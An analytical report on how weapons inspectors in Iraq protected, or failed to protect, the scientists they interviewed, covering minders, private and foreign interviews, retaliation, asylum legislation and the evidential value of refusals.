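# Protecting Scientists Who Talk to Weapons Inspectors

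## Why scientists' testimony matters and what can happen to them

Weapons inspectors check whether a state is keeping a promise not to make or hold certain weapons. They visit factories and laboratories, take samples, read records, and question the scientists and engineers who did the work. This questioning can put people in danger because a candid answer may reveal something a government wants hidden. Scientists in Iraq and Iran who held such knowledge have faced threats, detention and assassination. Protecting scientists means making it reasonable for them to talk, by keeping their names secret, moving them and their relatives abroad, compensating them for what they lose, or punishing anyone who harms them.

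Most of the evidence comes from Iraq, where UN inspectors worked from 1991 to 1998 and again in 2002 and 2003. The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists are the other main case. The same problem would arise under an international agreement to restrict AI research, since inspectors would want to question researchers at laboratories in rival states.

An inspectorate is the body that sends the inspectors, and the host state is the state they inspect. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) went into Iraq in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced it in 1999 and inspected Iraq from November 2002 until just before the American-led invasion in March 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, handled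 Iraq's nuclear programme. Boese's *Unfinished Business in Iraq* describes this division of labour. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, was an inspectorate only in a loose sense. It was a CIA mission with British and Australian members, and a CIA description lists a centre for interrogating detainees among its main parts.

### What a scientist can tell an inspector

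Al Hakam, a plant in the desert southwest of Baghdad, made anthrax for Iraq before the Gulf War. Inspectors first went there in September 1991 and returned in each of the next three years. They noticed air-defence units around the perimeter and bunker-like buildings, and became suspicious, but their samples tested negative and the safety standards looked too low for work with dangerous germs. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005), information about unexplained imports of growth media, nutrients for growing bacteria, finally discredited the cover story. Under that pressure, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that Al Hakam had produced biological weapons agents.

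Purchase records were more useful than site visits, but they could not show where all the anthrax had gone, because Iraq had destroyed its stocks in secret. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Iraq admitted making about 8,300 litres and said it had dumped all of it at Al Hakam, while UN specialists saw signs of about 6,800 litres more. By early 2003 the discrepancy was high on the UN's list of unresolved questions, and the US Secretary of State was citing the anthrax threat to the Security Council.

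After the invasion, Rihab Taha, the scientist who had run the Al Hakam plant, told American interrogators that in April 1991 her staff had moved anthrax from there to a bungalow near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces. Later that year they deactivated it chemically and dumped it among the barracks of the Special Republican Guard. *Bulk BW Agents*, an Iraq Survey Group annex on biological warfare (BW) agents, reports that the main reason they gave for their silence was fear of letting the regime know what they had left within sight of the palace.

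An inspector could hardly have found that spot without help from someone who had been there. The truth would have helped Iraq, because Taha was hiding the disposal of a weapon and her silence made the country look more dangerous than it was. The Iraq Survey Group still could not confirm that all the undeclared anthrax was gone, though it thought it very unlikely that any had survived until 2003. The Washington Times counts her silence among the things that contributed to the war, but that is harder to judge. Robert Kelley, a senior IAEA inspector at the time, recalls in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that inspection findings which cleared Iraq were not reaching policymakers in Washington, so a statement from Taha might not have reached them either.

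How much scientists' testimony adds depends on the weapon. The Iraq Survey Group's chapter *Biological Warfare* argues that a handful of good scientists with simple equipment can do most of the groundwork for a biological programme, and that the history of Iraq's programme is therefore largely the history of its experts. Those experts know what a machine was for and how quickly its use could change. David Kay, the Survey Group's first head, told Congress in his *Statement on the Interim Progress Report* that one of them had confirmed that a biopesticide production line could switch to anthrax within a week, given a seed stock (Kay, 2003). Chemical weapons leave more evidence behind. In the investigation of VX, a nerve agent, interviews helped inspectors to spot gaps in Iraq's declarations, but much of the proof came from purchase data and chemical residues.

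UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* warns that documents are easy to destroy, hide, withhold and forge, and that inspectors were unlikely to uncover a concealed programme through documents alone. It is nearly as critical of interviews. Inspectors who asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing answer did not get one, interpreters missed nuances, and colleagues who compared notes afterwards found that they had understood the same conversation very differently. Scientists can also lie or repeat what an official has told them to say, so their testimony is most useful for showing inspectors where to look next.

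### The scientist, the whistleblower, the defector and the spy

A scientist who answers an inspector's questions does so under rules that bind the host state. These rules usually come from a treaty, though in Iraq's case the UN Security Council set them after a war. The inspectorate chooses whom to interview and on what subject, and the host state usually knows about the interview. A whistleblower reports a violation on their own initiative. A defector talks after leaving the country, often while depending on the government they are talking to. A spy secretly passes information to a foreign intelligence service and works under its direction.

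One person can play more than one of these roles, but the differences between them affect how far a source should be believed. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons industry, defected to Jordan in August 1995. UNSCOM then obtained a large cache of documents and discovered that Iraq had misled it for four years, according to the UNSCOM report circulated with Türk and van Walsum's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands and Slovenia* (1999). By contrast, the defector known as Curveball, who was given asylum by Germany in 2000, told stories of germ factories on trucks that became part of the American case for war. The Survey Group later found no evidence that the factories existed. Kelley notes that defectors had much to gain by making things up.

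A host state may treat a scientist who only answers inspectors' questions as a spy, because both pass secret knowledge to foreigners and the state cannot see where it goes afterwards. Iraq had some grounds for this worry. Governments lent and paid almost all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors, and the United States supplied a U-2 reconnaissance plane. Iraq complained that the commission cared more about collecting intelligence, perhaps for hostile purposes, than about disarmament. UNMOVIC later acknowledged a strong perception that American influence had compromised its predecessor. It answered part of the complaint by putting most of its own staff on UN contracts and by accepting intelligence from governments without giving any in return. No such rule covered the Iraq Survey Group, and a scientist who spoke to it was speaking to an arm of the CIA, whatever he or she intended.

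A state with something to hide also has a less respectable motive for calling a witness a spy, which is to shift the blame for its own breach of an agreement. The state's accusers can also blur the line between scientist and spy. President Bush claimed in early 2003 that the Iraqi scientists whom inspectors were interviewing were really intelligence officers with coached answers. Kelley objects in a SIPRI essay that the inspectors knew the credentials of some of them from the 1990s.

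### Who can do harm, and what they want

The first threat to a scientist is their own government, which controls the police, the prisons and often the scientist's job. It wants to keep its secrets and frighten other potential witnesses. It may also want to avoid embarrassment, which Taha's staff seem to have feared. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, said in November 2002 that most earlier interviews had gone well, but that in quite a number of them Iraqi representatives had clearly intimidated the person answering. His remark appears in *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the British inquiry into the war. Iraqi scientists repeatedly refused to talk without minders, the officials who sit in on an interview or watch the person interviewed. Inspectors had to phrase their questions carefully because even an innocent mistake might put someone at risk.

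A foreign state that fears a weapons programme may try to recruit the scientists who know most about it, or to kill them, as happened to nuclear scientists in Iran. Someone planning such a killing has little use for a scientist's testimony and needs only their name, job and location. An inspectorate's list of people to interview could supply part of that.

The state questioning scientists can also harm them. According to Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005), a CIA report found that interrogators in Iraq had often detained the wrong people and did not know the subject, and estimated that 105 scientists and officials were still in custody. In a March 2005 note, the Iraq Survey Group described many detainees as very cooperative and some as overdue for release. *Nature*, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2005), reported that coalition policies had created a climate of fear that deterred potentially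 helpful researchers from talking.

An employer wants to protect its secrets, contracts and reputation, and can dismiss a scientist who talks or warn other employers against hiring them. In Iraq, this danger was hard to separate from the danger posed by the government, because a state commission ran the military industries. A scientist at a private company may be safe from arrest and still lose their career.

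Armed groups are the least predictable threat. Charles Duelfer, who succeeded Kay, told senators that many scientists "perceive a great risk in speaking with us" and mentioned their fear of the former regime's supporters (The Washington Times, 2004). Kay said a gunman killed one scientist within hours of a meeting with the Survey Group (Zakaria, *Two Iraqi WMD Scientists Shot for Helping U.S.*, Reuters). Such groups may want to punish collaboration, but they may also want the scientist alive. The Survey Group worried that insurgents would use Iraqi expertise to make their own unconventional weapons.

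### The scientist's choice

A simple inequality keeps the considerations apart. Speaking is worth it for the scientist if

B > p × (H₁ + H₂) + L

B is the weight of the reasons to speak, such as conscience or a wish to clear one's country of a false charge. The chance of exposure is p, meaning the chance that someone able to do harm learns the scientist's identity, work or statements. H₁ is the expected harm to the scientist if exposed, and H₂ is the expected harm to relatives. Both allow for the chance that the person who finds out does nothing. L is what the scientist loses even without exposure, such as a home left behind for an interview abroad.

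Only the danger that speaking adds should be counted, because a scientist whom the government already suspects, or whose name a foreign service already holds, runs some risk even by staying silent. Where several parties could harm the scientist, each needs its own p and H, since a secret can be safe from an employer but not from an intelligence service.

Rearranging the condition gives p < (B − L) / (H₁ + H₂). In an invented example, the reasons to speak are worth 20 and the unavoidable loss is 5. If exposure would end a career that the scientist values at 50, the scientist should speak as long as the chance of exposure is below 30 per cent. If exposure would lead to deaths, which the scientist counts as a loss of 1,000, the limit drops to 1.5 per cent, so this scientist needs much better secrecy. If L is larger than B, even perfect secrecy will not persuade anyone to speak.

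Probably nobody in Baghdad calculated this formally, and a scientist's decision depends on what he or she believes p to be. An inspectorate that keeps secrets very well may still hear nothing if its witnesses have no way of knowing that it does.

Protections can shift the balance in four ways. One is to hide the speaker, which lowers p. This works best when many people could have supplied the same fact. It would have done little for Taha, because if she had told inspectors in private, they would have wanted to dig near the palace, and the regime would have had only a small crew to suspect.

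Moving the scientist lowers H by putting them out of reach, provided that the relatives who might suffer instead go too. It also raises L, often greatly, because the scientist gives up a home and perhaps a profession. Leaving is also a signal, so anyone left behind may be worse off than if the scientist had stayed and kept quiet.

Compensating scientists who talk makes up for lost salary or position, whether or not exposure caused the loss, but it cannot help those who are killed. Paying them more than they lost is a problem because it rewards people for having something to tell, and Kay was certain that some defectors had fabricated much of what they supplied.

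The fourth way is to deter those who would retaliate, which lowers H by making them less likely to act on what they know. For deterrence to work, somebody must detect the harm, show that it was a response to the testimony, and impose a penalty that matters to the culprit. A company with assets and a licence to lose is much easier to deter than an insurgent cell. Deterrence also conflicts with secrecy, because proving that an employer dismissed a scientist for talking to inspectors requires establishing that the scientist talked.

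## Threats against Iraqi scientists before and after the 2003 war

Saddam Hussein's government did not need proof that a scientist had talked to inspectors before it punished him. In the 1990s, one of its officials often sat in on the interview and could report what he said. Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, lists these minders among the main problems that UNSCOM and the IAEA faced between 1991 and 1998. Iraqis also tipped off sites before surprise inspections and bugged the inspectors' hotels and offices.

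A minder's presence alone could spoil an interview, because the government would hear every answer and the safest course for a scientist was to repeat the official account. In *Deputy Secretary Wolfowitz Speech on Iraq Disarmament*, Paul Wolfowitz (2003) recounts that Richard Spertzel, who inspected Iraq's biological programme for UNSCOM, once told Rihab Taha that he knew she was lying and asked her why. She replied, "It is not a lie when you are ordered to lie." Wolfowitz was then the second most senior official at the Pentagon and was arguing that Iraq had failed to disarm, so he had reason to pick the most damning stories.

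Removing the minder from the room would not have reassured every scientist. David Kay, who led some of the early inspections, recalled that in 1991 his team found a document warning a site's security chief that Kay was coming. The warning had gone out within 48 hours of the decision to put him in charge, when fewer than ten people in the inspectorate were supposed to know the plan. Wolfowitz also mentioned reports that Iraqi intelligence had recruited UN inspectors as informants. A scientist who suspected any of this had good reason to doubt that inspectors could keep what they heard secret.

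Scientists also knew what had happened to Hussein Kamel, whose defection in 1995 did much to expose the weapons programmes. The regime lured him back to Iraq and had him killed. Because Kamel was a defector from the ruling family, his death is a poor guide to what an engineer risked by answering inspectors' questions about fermenters, but it probably discouraged scientists from talking.

### Private interviews, 2002 to 2003

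In November 2002 the Security Council tried to deal with the problem in Resolution 1441. The resolution required Iraq to name everyone who had worked on its weapons programmes and to let inspectors interview anyone, at a time and place the inspectors chose, without Iraqi officials present. It did not specify what would happen if someone declined.

By 27 January 2003 UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for private interviews. All of them said they would speak only at the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, or with an Iraqi official in the room, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003). A day later, a joint press statement from UNMOVIC and the IAEA (2003) put the number of people asked at 16, and UNMOVIC had still not held a private interview. One man had come to the Al Hayat Hotel in Baghdad with an official and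 insisted that the official stay as his witness. Two more scientists refused on 30 January. Fisher (2003), in *2 More Iraq Scientists Reject Private Interviews With Inspectors*, counted at least 18 refusals since the chief inspectors had visited Baghdad the week before.

The first acceptances came in February. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, three people who had earlier turned UNMOVIC down agreed to its terms shortly before Hans Blix returned to Baghdad, and he told the Security Council that their interviews had been informative. On 7 March, Blix (2003) reported in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. By the time the inspectors left on 18 March, they had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested, according to the Arms Control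 Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable, because the first counts people and the second counts interviews.

Much of the remaining trouble was over tape recorders. In March, a researcher in the chemical field told UNMOVIC that he would talk only if the conversation was taped, and the inspectors called off the interview. It was the fifth since 28 February to fail over a condition set by the interviewee, according to a UN statement on the IAEA website. Nine private interviews had gone ahead in the same period. UNMOVIC's objection makes sense because the government could force a scientist who left with a recording to hand it over, and would then hear everything a minder would have heard.

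The IAEA was less strict than UNMOVIC. Iraq had given it an updated list of 430 key technical staff from the old nuclear programme, and it interviewed 17 people at places it chose. At first they refused to see inspectors without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but asked for a recording, and in the end two spoke in private without one, according to the IAEA account quoted by the Iraq Inquiry. UN News' *Iraqi personnel decline UN request for private interviews* reports that when a man at the former Al Jesira facility declined to be alone with IAEA inspectors in late January, they questioned him in front of a Directorate official. UNMOVIC cancelled its own interviews that week because the interviewees would not meet inspectors alone.

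The IAEA reported that most of its 17 interviews had been of significant help. UNMOVIC faced a different problem, so the IAEA's results do not show that UNMOVIC was too fussy. A nuclear inspector can check much of what an engineer says against heavy equipment and procurement records, so even a guarded answer may be useful. UNMOVIC wanted to know how much anthrax and nerve agent Iraq had secretly destroyed in 1991, and Iraq said it had no documents to prove it. An answer given in front of a minder would have added little to Iraq's official declaration.

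Iraq gave UNMOVIC 31 lists of scientists, five of which named experts who had handled or destroyed prohibited materials. Several of these experts had helped to destroy anthrax, about which Taha and her staff were keeping a secret, but the inspectors left before they could interview them.

### Why a scientist might want a minder in the room

When Blix reported the 11 refusals in January, he suggested that the people invited might want evidence that they had said nothing the authorities did not want them to say. A minder could provide that evidence, even though the minder was presumed to be the threat.

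The Iraqi government knew whom the inspectors had invited and when each interview started and ended. In early March, one senior scientist spent about four hours with UNMOVIC without an Iraqi witness, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews*. A scientist in that position could come under suspicion even if he told the inspectors nothing new. If a satellite picture or someone else's tip led them a week later to a building the government had hoped to hide, he would have no minder or tape to prove that he had kept quiet.

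A private interview therefore protects a scientist who wants to reveal something but endangers one who does not. Even the scientist who wants to talk has a reason to refuse, because if nearly all his colleagues ask for a witness, agreeing to go without one suggests that he has something to say. An inspector therefore cannot tell from a refusal whether a scientist wants to talk.

This also means that accepting becomes safer as more people do it. After 11 refusals, the first person to say yes would have stood out. Accepting carried less risk in March, when Blix told the Council that the Iraqi side seemed to have encouraged people not to ask for minders or tapes, and seven accepted within a week. But those seven may equally have been obeying officials. A scientist who refused in January and accepted in March because officials wanted him to each time was no freer to speak. Blix said that freedom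 from undue influence was still difficult to secure inside Iraq, and he planned to ask for interviews abroad.

### The alleged order to kill scientists

On 23 January 2003, four days before Blix reported the 11 refusals, Wolfowitz attributed the scientists' reluctance to fear of being killed. He told an audience in New York that the United States knew from "multiple sources" that Saddam had ordered the killing of any scientist who cooperated in an interview, along with the scientist's family. He also said that officials were coaching scientists and that intelligence officers were posing as scientists.

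He did not name the sources. When an audience member asked why Americans should take such claims on trust, he replied that explaining how the government had learned some things would put somebody's life at risk. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it meant outsiders could not check his claims. He conceded in the same session that the government might have been misinformed on some points.

General Hossam Mohammed Amin, Iraq's chief liaison with the inspectors, said instead that the government had encouraged half a dozen scientists to meet the inspectors alone and that the scientists had refused. Al Bawaba's *Iraqi scientists refuse private interviews with U.N. inspectors* (2003) reported his remarks alongside Wolfowitz's. Amin's account is weak evidence that there was no death order, because a government can easily encourage interviews in public while forbidding them in private.

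The later interviews are better evidence. Ten scientists had met UNMOVIC alone by 7 March, which is hard to explain if they believed that the regime would kill anyone who cooperated, and their children too. Perhaps no such order existed, or the scientists had not heard of it. Perhaps officials had let them know that they could safely attend as long as they gave nothing away. This last possibility fits Wolfowitz's claim fairly well, since he spoke of scientists who cooperated, not of everyone who attended an interview.

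Some of Wolfowitz's evidence may have come from defectors. Miller (2003) reported the claim in the New York Times under the headline *Defectors Bolster U.S. Case Against Iraq*, which credited them. But Squassoni notes that there were no known defectors from the Iraqi weapons programmes while the inspectors were in the country. Someone who had left earlier could describe how the regime treated people who talked, but could hardly have witnessed an order about interviews that had not yet begun, though an informant still inside Iraq might have. Wolfowitz's speech also relied on defectors for its claim about mobile germ factories, a discredited story that came from Curveball. In October 2003 Kay told Congress that some defectors might have been under the direct control of Iraqi intelligence.

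After the invasion, the Survey Group could question the scientists, the officials who had supervised them and eventually Saddam. Kay reported orders to conceal information. Scientists said officials had told them to hide Iraq's continuing ability to make fuel for banned missiles. Officials preparing for the UN inspections had explicit orders not to declare a laboratory complex in a prison. Several scientists had kept nuclear documents and equipment on senior officials' instructions and had not revealed them to the inspectors.

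Neither Kay's statement nor the key findings of *Regime Strategic Intent*, the Survey Group's 2004 chapter on Saddam's aims, mention an order to kill scientists. That does not rule one out. According to the same chapter, Saddam's lieutenants had no written plan for his weapons programmes and knew what he wanted from long association and infrequent spoken remarks. A threat could have been passed on in the same way. The claim remains unconfirmed, and it may have been a specific version of a general fear. That fear was well founded, since scientists who remembered Hussein Kamel had reason to be afraid even if they had never heard of an order.

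### What a refusal tells an inspector

Wolfowitz treated the intimidation of scientists as a very clear sign of Iraq's intentions. A refusal to talk is evidence of a hidden programme only to the extent that scientists are more likely to refuse when there is a programme than when there is none. Wolfowitz did not make that comparison.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows by how much. Let r₁ be the chance that a scientist refuses if there is a hidden programme, and r₀ the chance that he refuses if there is none. If an inspector starts with even odds, then after a refusal

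probability of a hidden programme = r₁ / (r₁ + r₀)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that scientists are terrified because a private interview is dangerous whether or not there is a weapons programme. They refuse 95 per cent of the time if there is one and 90 per cent of the time if there is not. If an inspector initially thinks the probability of a programme is 50 per cent, a refusal raises it only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 per cent, so the inspector learns almost nothing.

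Now suppose that protecting the scientists cuts the refusal rates to 60 per cent if there is a weapons programme and 10 per cent if there is not. The probability of a programme given a refusal is now 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or 86 per cent. Protection is usually defended as a way to get people to talk, but in this example it also makes the remaining refusals useful evidence.

The refusals of the 11 people whom UNMOVIC had asked by late January may have been worth little more as evidence than a single refusal. Their decisions were far from independent, because they lived under the same government and had probably heard the same warnings. Even if they had decided independently, at the rates of 95 and 90 per cent for frightened scientists, their refusals together would have raised the probability only to 64 per cent. It would take about 33 independent refusals from frightened scientists to match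 one from a protected scientist.

The weakest assumption in the example is that protection works much better on scientists with nothing to hide. If it cut the refusal rates to 60 and 55 per cent instead, a refusal would bring the inspector's estimate only to 52 per cent. There is some reason to expect a larger gap, because a scientist in a country without a secret programme may be held back mainly by fear, which protection can reduce. One who has worked on a secret programme may also be loyal to it or fear prosecution, and neither relocation nor secrecy changes loyalty. But Taha's staff had no anthrax left and still had a dangerous secret about where they had put it, so a refusal rate of 10 per cent may be too low for a country like Iraq.

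Wolfowitz's claim about the death order also weakens his use of the refusals as evidence of a weapons programme. If every scientist believed that talking meant death, they would all refuse whether or not Iraq had a programme, so their refusals would not be evidence of one. He could reply that the order would itself be evidence, since a government with nothing to hide has less reason to threaten its scientists. That is fair in general, but it is less persuasive for a regime that, in Kay's description, ruled through fear and terror and kept its secrets the same way, because such a regime might well threaten its scientists out of habit.

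The suspected stockpiles were never found. Blix (2003) reported in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes. Kay had found no stocks by October 2003, and the Survey Group concluded a year later that Iraq's capability had been essentially destroyed in 1991. So Iraq had no stockpiles to protect when the scientists turned UNMOVIC down in January. One country's experience is not enough to establish that r₀ is 90 per cent, but it is a strong reason not to assume that r₀ is low.

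However, Iraq was hiding other things. Kay described undeclared laboratories run by the intelligence service, a vial of live botulinum bacteria in a scientist's home, and design work on missiles with several times the permitted range. People who inferred from the refusals that Iraq was concealing something were right, but they were wrong if they also inferred that it had chemical and biological weapons ready for use, which was the conclusion that mattered for the decision to go to war.

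### After the regime fell

The government that had supplied the minders collapsed in April 2003. According to Duelfer's *Finding the Truth*, an article for a CIA journal, most of the weapons scientists whom American forces had not detained were willing to help at first. Then American officials said publicly that weapons technicians might be put on trial, which Duelfer calls ill-advised, and the scientists began to avoid the Survey Group. As the insurgency grew, they also feared revenge.

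An Iraqi scientist was killed by a single shot to the back of the head outside his apartment within hours of meeting the Iraq Survey Group, according to David Kay's account in the Iraq Inquiry's *The search for WMD*. A second scientist was hit by six bullets and survived, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *WMD questions linger*, published in October 2003.

Neither account identifies a gunman. The main evidence that the first shooting was retaliation is its timing, and people were shot in Baghdad in 2003 for many reasons. Still, a single shot to the back of the head within hours of the meeting looks much more like a planned killing than a robbery. If it was retaliation, the killers probably did not need to know what the scientist had said, since someone could have seen the Americans arrive or the scientist go to meet them.

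The Survey Group began meeting its sources less publicly, but only after many Iraqis had reported threats. By then, the Group could barely protect its own people. In September 2003 alone, a bomb at its base in Irbil injured four staff, gunmen blocked a two-person team that escaped by firing through its own windscreen, and mortars hit its headquarters in Baghdad.

By November 2004 the danger had ended site visits. In its last months the Iraq Survey Group could interview only members of the old Monitoring Directorate, whose job had been to deal with inspectors, and detainees at Camp Cropper, a prison at Baghdad airport.

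Fear of prosecution kept some detainees quiet even though the regime could no longer harm them. *Regime Strategic Intent* describes how many of them blamed colleagues who were dead or had fled abroad, or told interrogators what the Americans already knew. Ali Hasan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali, talked colourfully and at length but never about anything that would implicate him in a crime. But Sabir al-Duri, a former intelligence general, was so forthcoming that he connected himself with torture and with assassinations abroad. These men were senior officials, not laboratory scientists, but Kay met the same obstacle when he investigated reports that Iraq had tested chemical and biological agents on people. Progress was slow because people with relevant knowledge feared being charged with crimes against humanity.

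American forces often detained the wrong people, partly because they worked from a blacklist drawn up before the war. Duelfer found in 2005 that it had left out some "very despicable individuals" and included technocrats and even opponents of Saddam, who ended up in jail or on the run. Many detainees went through dozens of questioning sessions with as many as four debriefers, and Salon reports that the scientists could easily work out which answers their interrogators wanted. The Americans were thus unintentionally coaching witnesses, which Wolfowitz had accused Iraqi officials of doing deliberately before the war.

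The Survey Group called the detainees a vital primary source. Because so many of the key people were in one place, it could compare their accounts with each other and with captured documents. Many had been held solely because of their part in the weapons programmes, and by the spring of 2005 that reason no longer applied. Duelfer wrote that the debriefing was exhausted and that holding the 105 still in custody served no further purpose for the weapons inquiry. "Others may have reasons for not letting them go," he told the Guardian. A scientist who was still free and deciding whether to come forward would have noticed that cooperation had not got the detainees released.

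## Interviews abroad, asylum and visas

Interviews outside Iraq would have avoided much of what went wrong in Baghdad. No minder could have sat in, the police could not have collected a tape at the door, and a scientist afraid to go home might not have had to. In the autumn of 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the power to arrange such interviews, and the US Senate voted to let up to 500 Iraqi scientists settle in America. No scientist left Iraq under either measure before the war.

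### Four different offers

Getting a scientist out can mean four things, and each protects against different dangers for a different length of time.

In a temporary interview abroad, the scientist flies to a place such as Cyprus, answers questions and goes home. For those few days, the scientist's own government cannot listen in or make an arrest. That protection ends when the scientist returns, and the government knows exactly who travelled.

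Safe conduct is a promise that someone can travel without arrest or harm. A scientist who plans to return needs it from the host state, and it lasts only as long as that government keeps its word. The Iraqi regime killed Hussein Kamel after he went back. Resolution 1441 forbade Iraq to threaten UN and IAEA staff, or the personnel of states enforcing the Council's resolutions, but it did not forbid threats against the people inspectors interviewed or demand safe conduct for scientists.

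Asylum is another state's legal protection against return to a country where the person would be persecuted, and it lasts as long as that danger does. Inspectors cannot grant it, as five arms-control experts told senators in a letter published by the Institute for Science and International Security (2002). They added that most Iraqi scientists would not want to go home after an interview abroad.

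Permanent residence lets a scientist live and work in a country indefinitely, even if the regime at home falls and the danger ends, so the scientist can plan a career there. But neither asylum nor permanent residence protects relatives who stay behind.

### The clause in Resolution 1441

The Bush administration had argued since September 2002 that defecting scientists would be more useful than site inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Give Asylum to Key Iraqis*. In a speech on 7 October, the president said that Iraq must let witnesses leave the country for interviews and take their families with them. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy head, agreed. He said that UNSCOM had been able to talk to people freely only in rare cases of defection, and that with 100 green cards (US permanent residence permits) it "could have quickly accounted for the weapons programs",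 though this was a guess, because UNSCOM never tried it.

The experts who wrote to the senators also saw a benefit beyond testimony. They argued that Saddam would find it very hard to restart work on a nuclear bomb if just a few dozen of his nuclear scientists resettled abroad.

The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 8 November. The text, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), allowed inspectors "at their discretion" to hold interviews outside Iraq and to help interviewees travel with family members, but it did not define family. The American draft had said that interviews "shall" take place without Iraqi observers, but the final version let the inspectors decide whether observers could be present. Governments could recommend people to interview, but the inspectors could ignore their recommendations.

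Washington wanted Hans Blix to use the new power quickly. Nadis reports in *Spiriting away scientists* that in early December it asked UNMOVIC to court defectors aggressively, and that some American officials favoured removing weapons experts by force if they would not leave willingly. Blix refused, telling a press conference that "we are not going to abduct anybody" and that UNMOVIC was not "serving as a defection agency".

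Some of Hans Blix's objections were practical. According to *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, he said in November that he understood the need for interviews abroad but wondered how anyone could take people out if the Iraqi government would not let them go. American officials said he also worried about what would happen to scientists' extended families. He had to protect UNMOVIC's independence too, since an inspectorate that recruited defectors at Washington's request would have seemed to confirm Iraq's old complaint that inspectors were collecting intelligence.

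On 10 January 2003 American officials disclosed that the United States had promised the UN it would permanently resettle scientists who provided information, and perhaps some of their relatives. The United States had given the inspectors 80 to 100 names and wanted Blix to invite about two dozen of them to Cyprus, possibly within a week. Officials thought that about 500 of the estimated 18,000 people who had worked on Iraq's weapons might know something significant.

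### No interview abroad before the war

UNMOVIC never invited Iraqi scientists to interviews abroad. Time reported that it was determined to hold some before Blix's report of 27 January, but none had taken place by then. MEED's *Blix and El-Baradei brief UN on weapons inspections process* reported that Iraq's General Amin had already said nobody was prepared to go. At the end of February, UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003) described the practical arrangements as still under examination. Blix told the Council on 7 March that he would request interviews abroad "shortly", but the inspectors left Iraq eleven days later.

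The IAEA got a little further. According to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), it had settled where the interviews would take place, whom it would invite, and what guarantees those who wanted asylum would have, but inspections stopped before it held any. It did interview three Iraqi exiles outside the country, but they had already left, so their interviews could not show whether anyone still in Iraq would accept an invitation.

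Nobody can say how much these interviews would have revealed. Blix told the Council in June 2003 that the regime had cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews, as the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) records.

### The American bills

American immigration law offered few places to the scientists Washington hoped to attract. The existing programme for people with useful intelligence could admit 100 a year from all countries, and family members counted towards the limit, according to the experts' letter. If 500 Iraqis had each brought four relatives, they would have filled the programme for 25 years.

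Senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter introduced the Iraqi Scientists Liberation Act in October 2002 to get round this limit. The Senate approved it by voice vote just before adjourning for the year. Fox News reported that the House had one meeting left to pass it. The House did not act, and the bill lapsed.

The Senate tried again with the *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003*, which it passed on 20 March, two days after the inspectors left Iraq and a day after the war began. The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 24 March (U.S. Congress, version of 24 March 2003) but never passed it.

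The administration may not have needed the bill. One official told the Los Angeles Times that there were several other legal ways to give the scientists permanent residence, but a scientist in Baghdad would have had to trust that assurance. Senator Patrick Leahy, a sponsor of the 2003 bill, warned in the Congressional Record (2003) that a recent law had accidentally removed the fees that paid for processing asylum and refugee applications, leaving the future of both programmes uncertain.

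Agres's *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* describes the 2003 bill as an offer of permanent residence in exchange for information, but the bill's terms were more restrictive. It would have admitted up to 500 scientists, engineers and technicians, not counting relatives. Each had to possess "critical and reliable information" about Iraq's weapons, be willing to give it to the US government, and face danger as a result. The Attorney General would decide who qualified, and no court could review the decision.

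Those admitted would at first have received temporary status. They would have had to report their whereabouts, commit no serious crimes and tell the US government everything they knew about the Iraqi programmes. They would also have had to waive their right to contest deportation, except on the grounds that they would face persecution or torture where they were sent. The Attorney General could later have granted them permanent residence.

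The bill was more generous about families. It covered spouses, parents, and married and unmarried children, and it let the Attorney General add other relatives.

Congress had once made a similar offer with fewer conditions. The *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992* set aside visas for scientists and engineers from the former Soviet republics who had expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields. Recipients became permanent residents without needing a job offer or having to disclose what they knew. The aim was to stop hostile governments from hiring them, according to the Immigration and Naturalization Service's *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1995). Their spouses and children could come too and did not count toward the limit of 750 visas, but the Act made no provision for parents.

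About 300 of the 750 visas were unused when the programme expired in October 1996, according to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services' *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (2005). Congress revived it in September 2002 for another four years and raised the limit to 950. The rule implementing the revival took effect only in May 2005, with 16 months left.

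Paperwork probably explains part of the low take-up. Applicants had to document their expertise, and some of the best qualified could not, because their work was secret and colleagues who vouched for them risked punishment. The Service also received impressive testimonials for people who did not qualify. It eventually allowed its staff to check claims with agencies such as the Pentagon and the CIA. Iraqi scientists would have been easier to identify, since inspectors already had most of their names.

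The 1992 Act is a poor guide to how many Iraqis would have accepted an American visa. Congress designed it for scientists who might sell their skills abroad because of economic collapse, and it did not require them to be in danger.

### An offer Hamza refused

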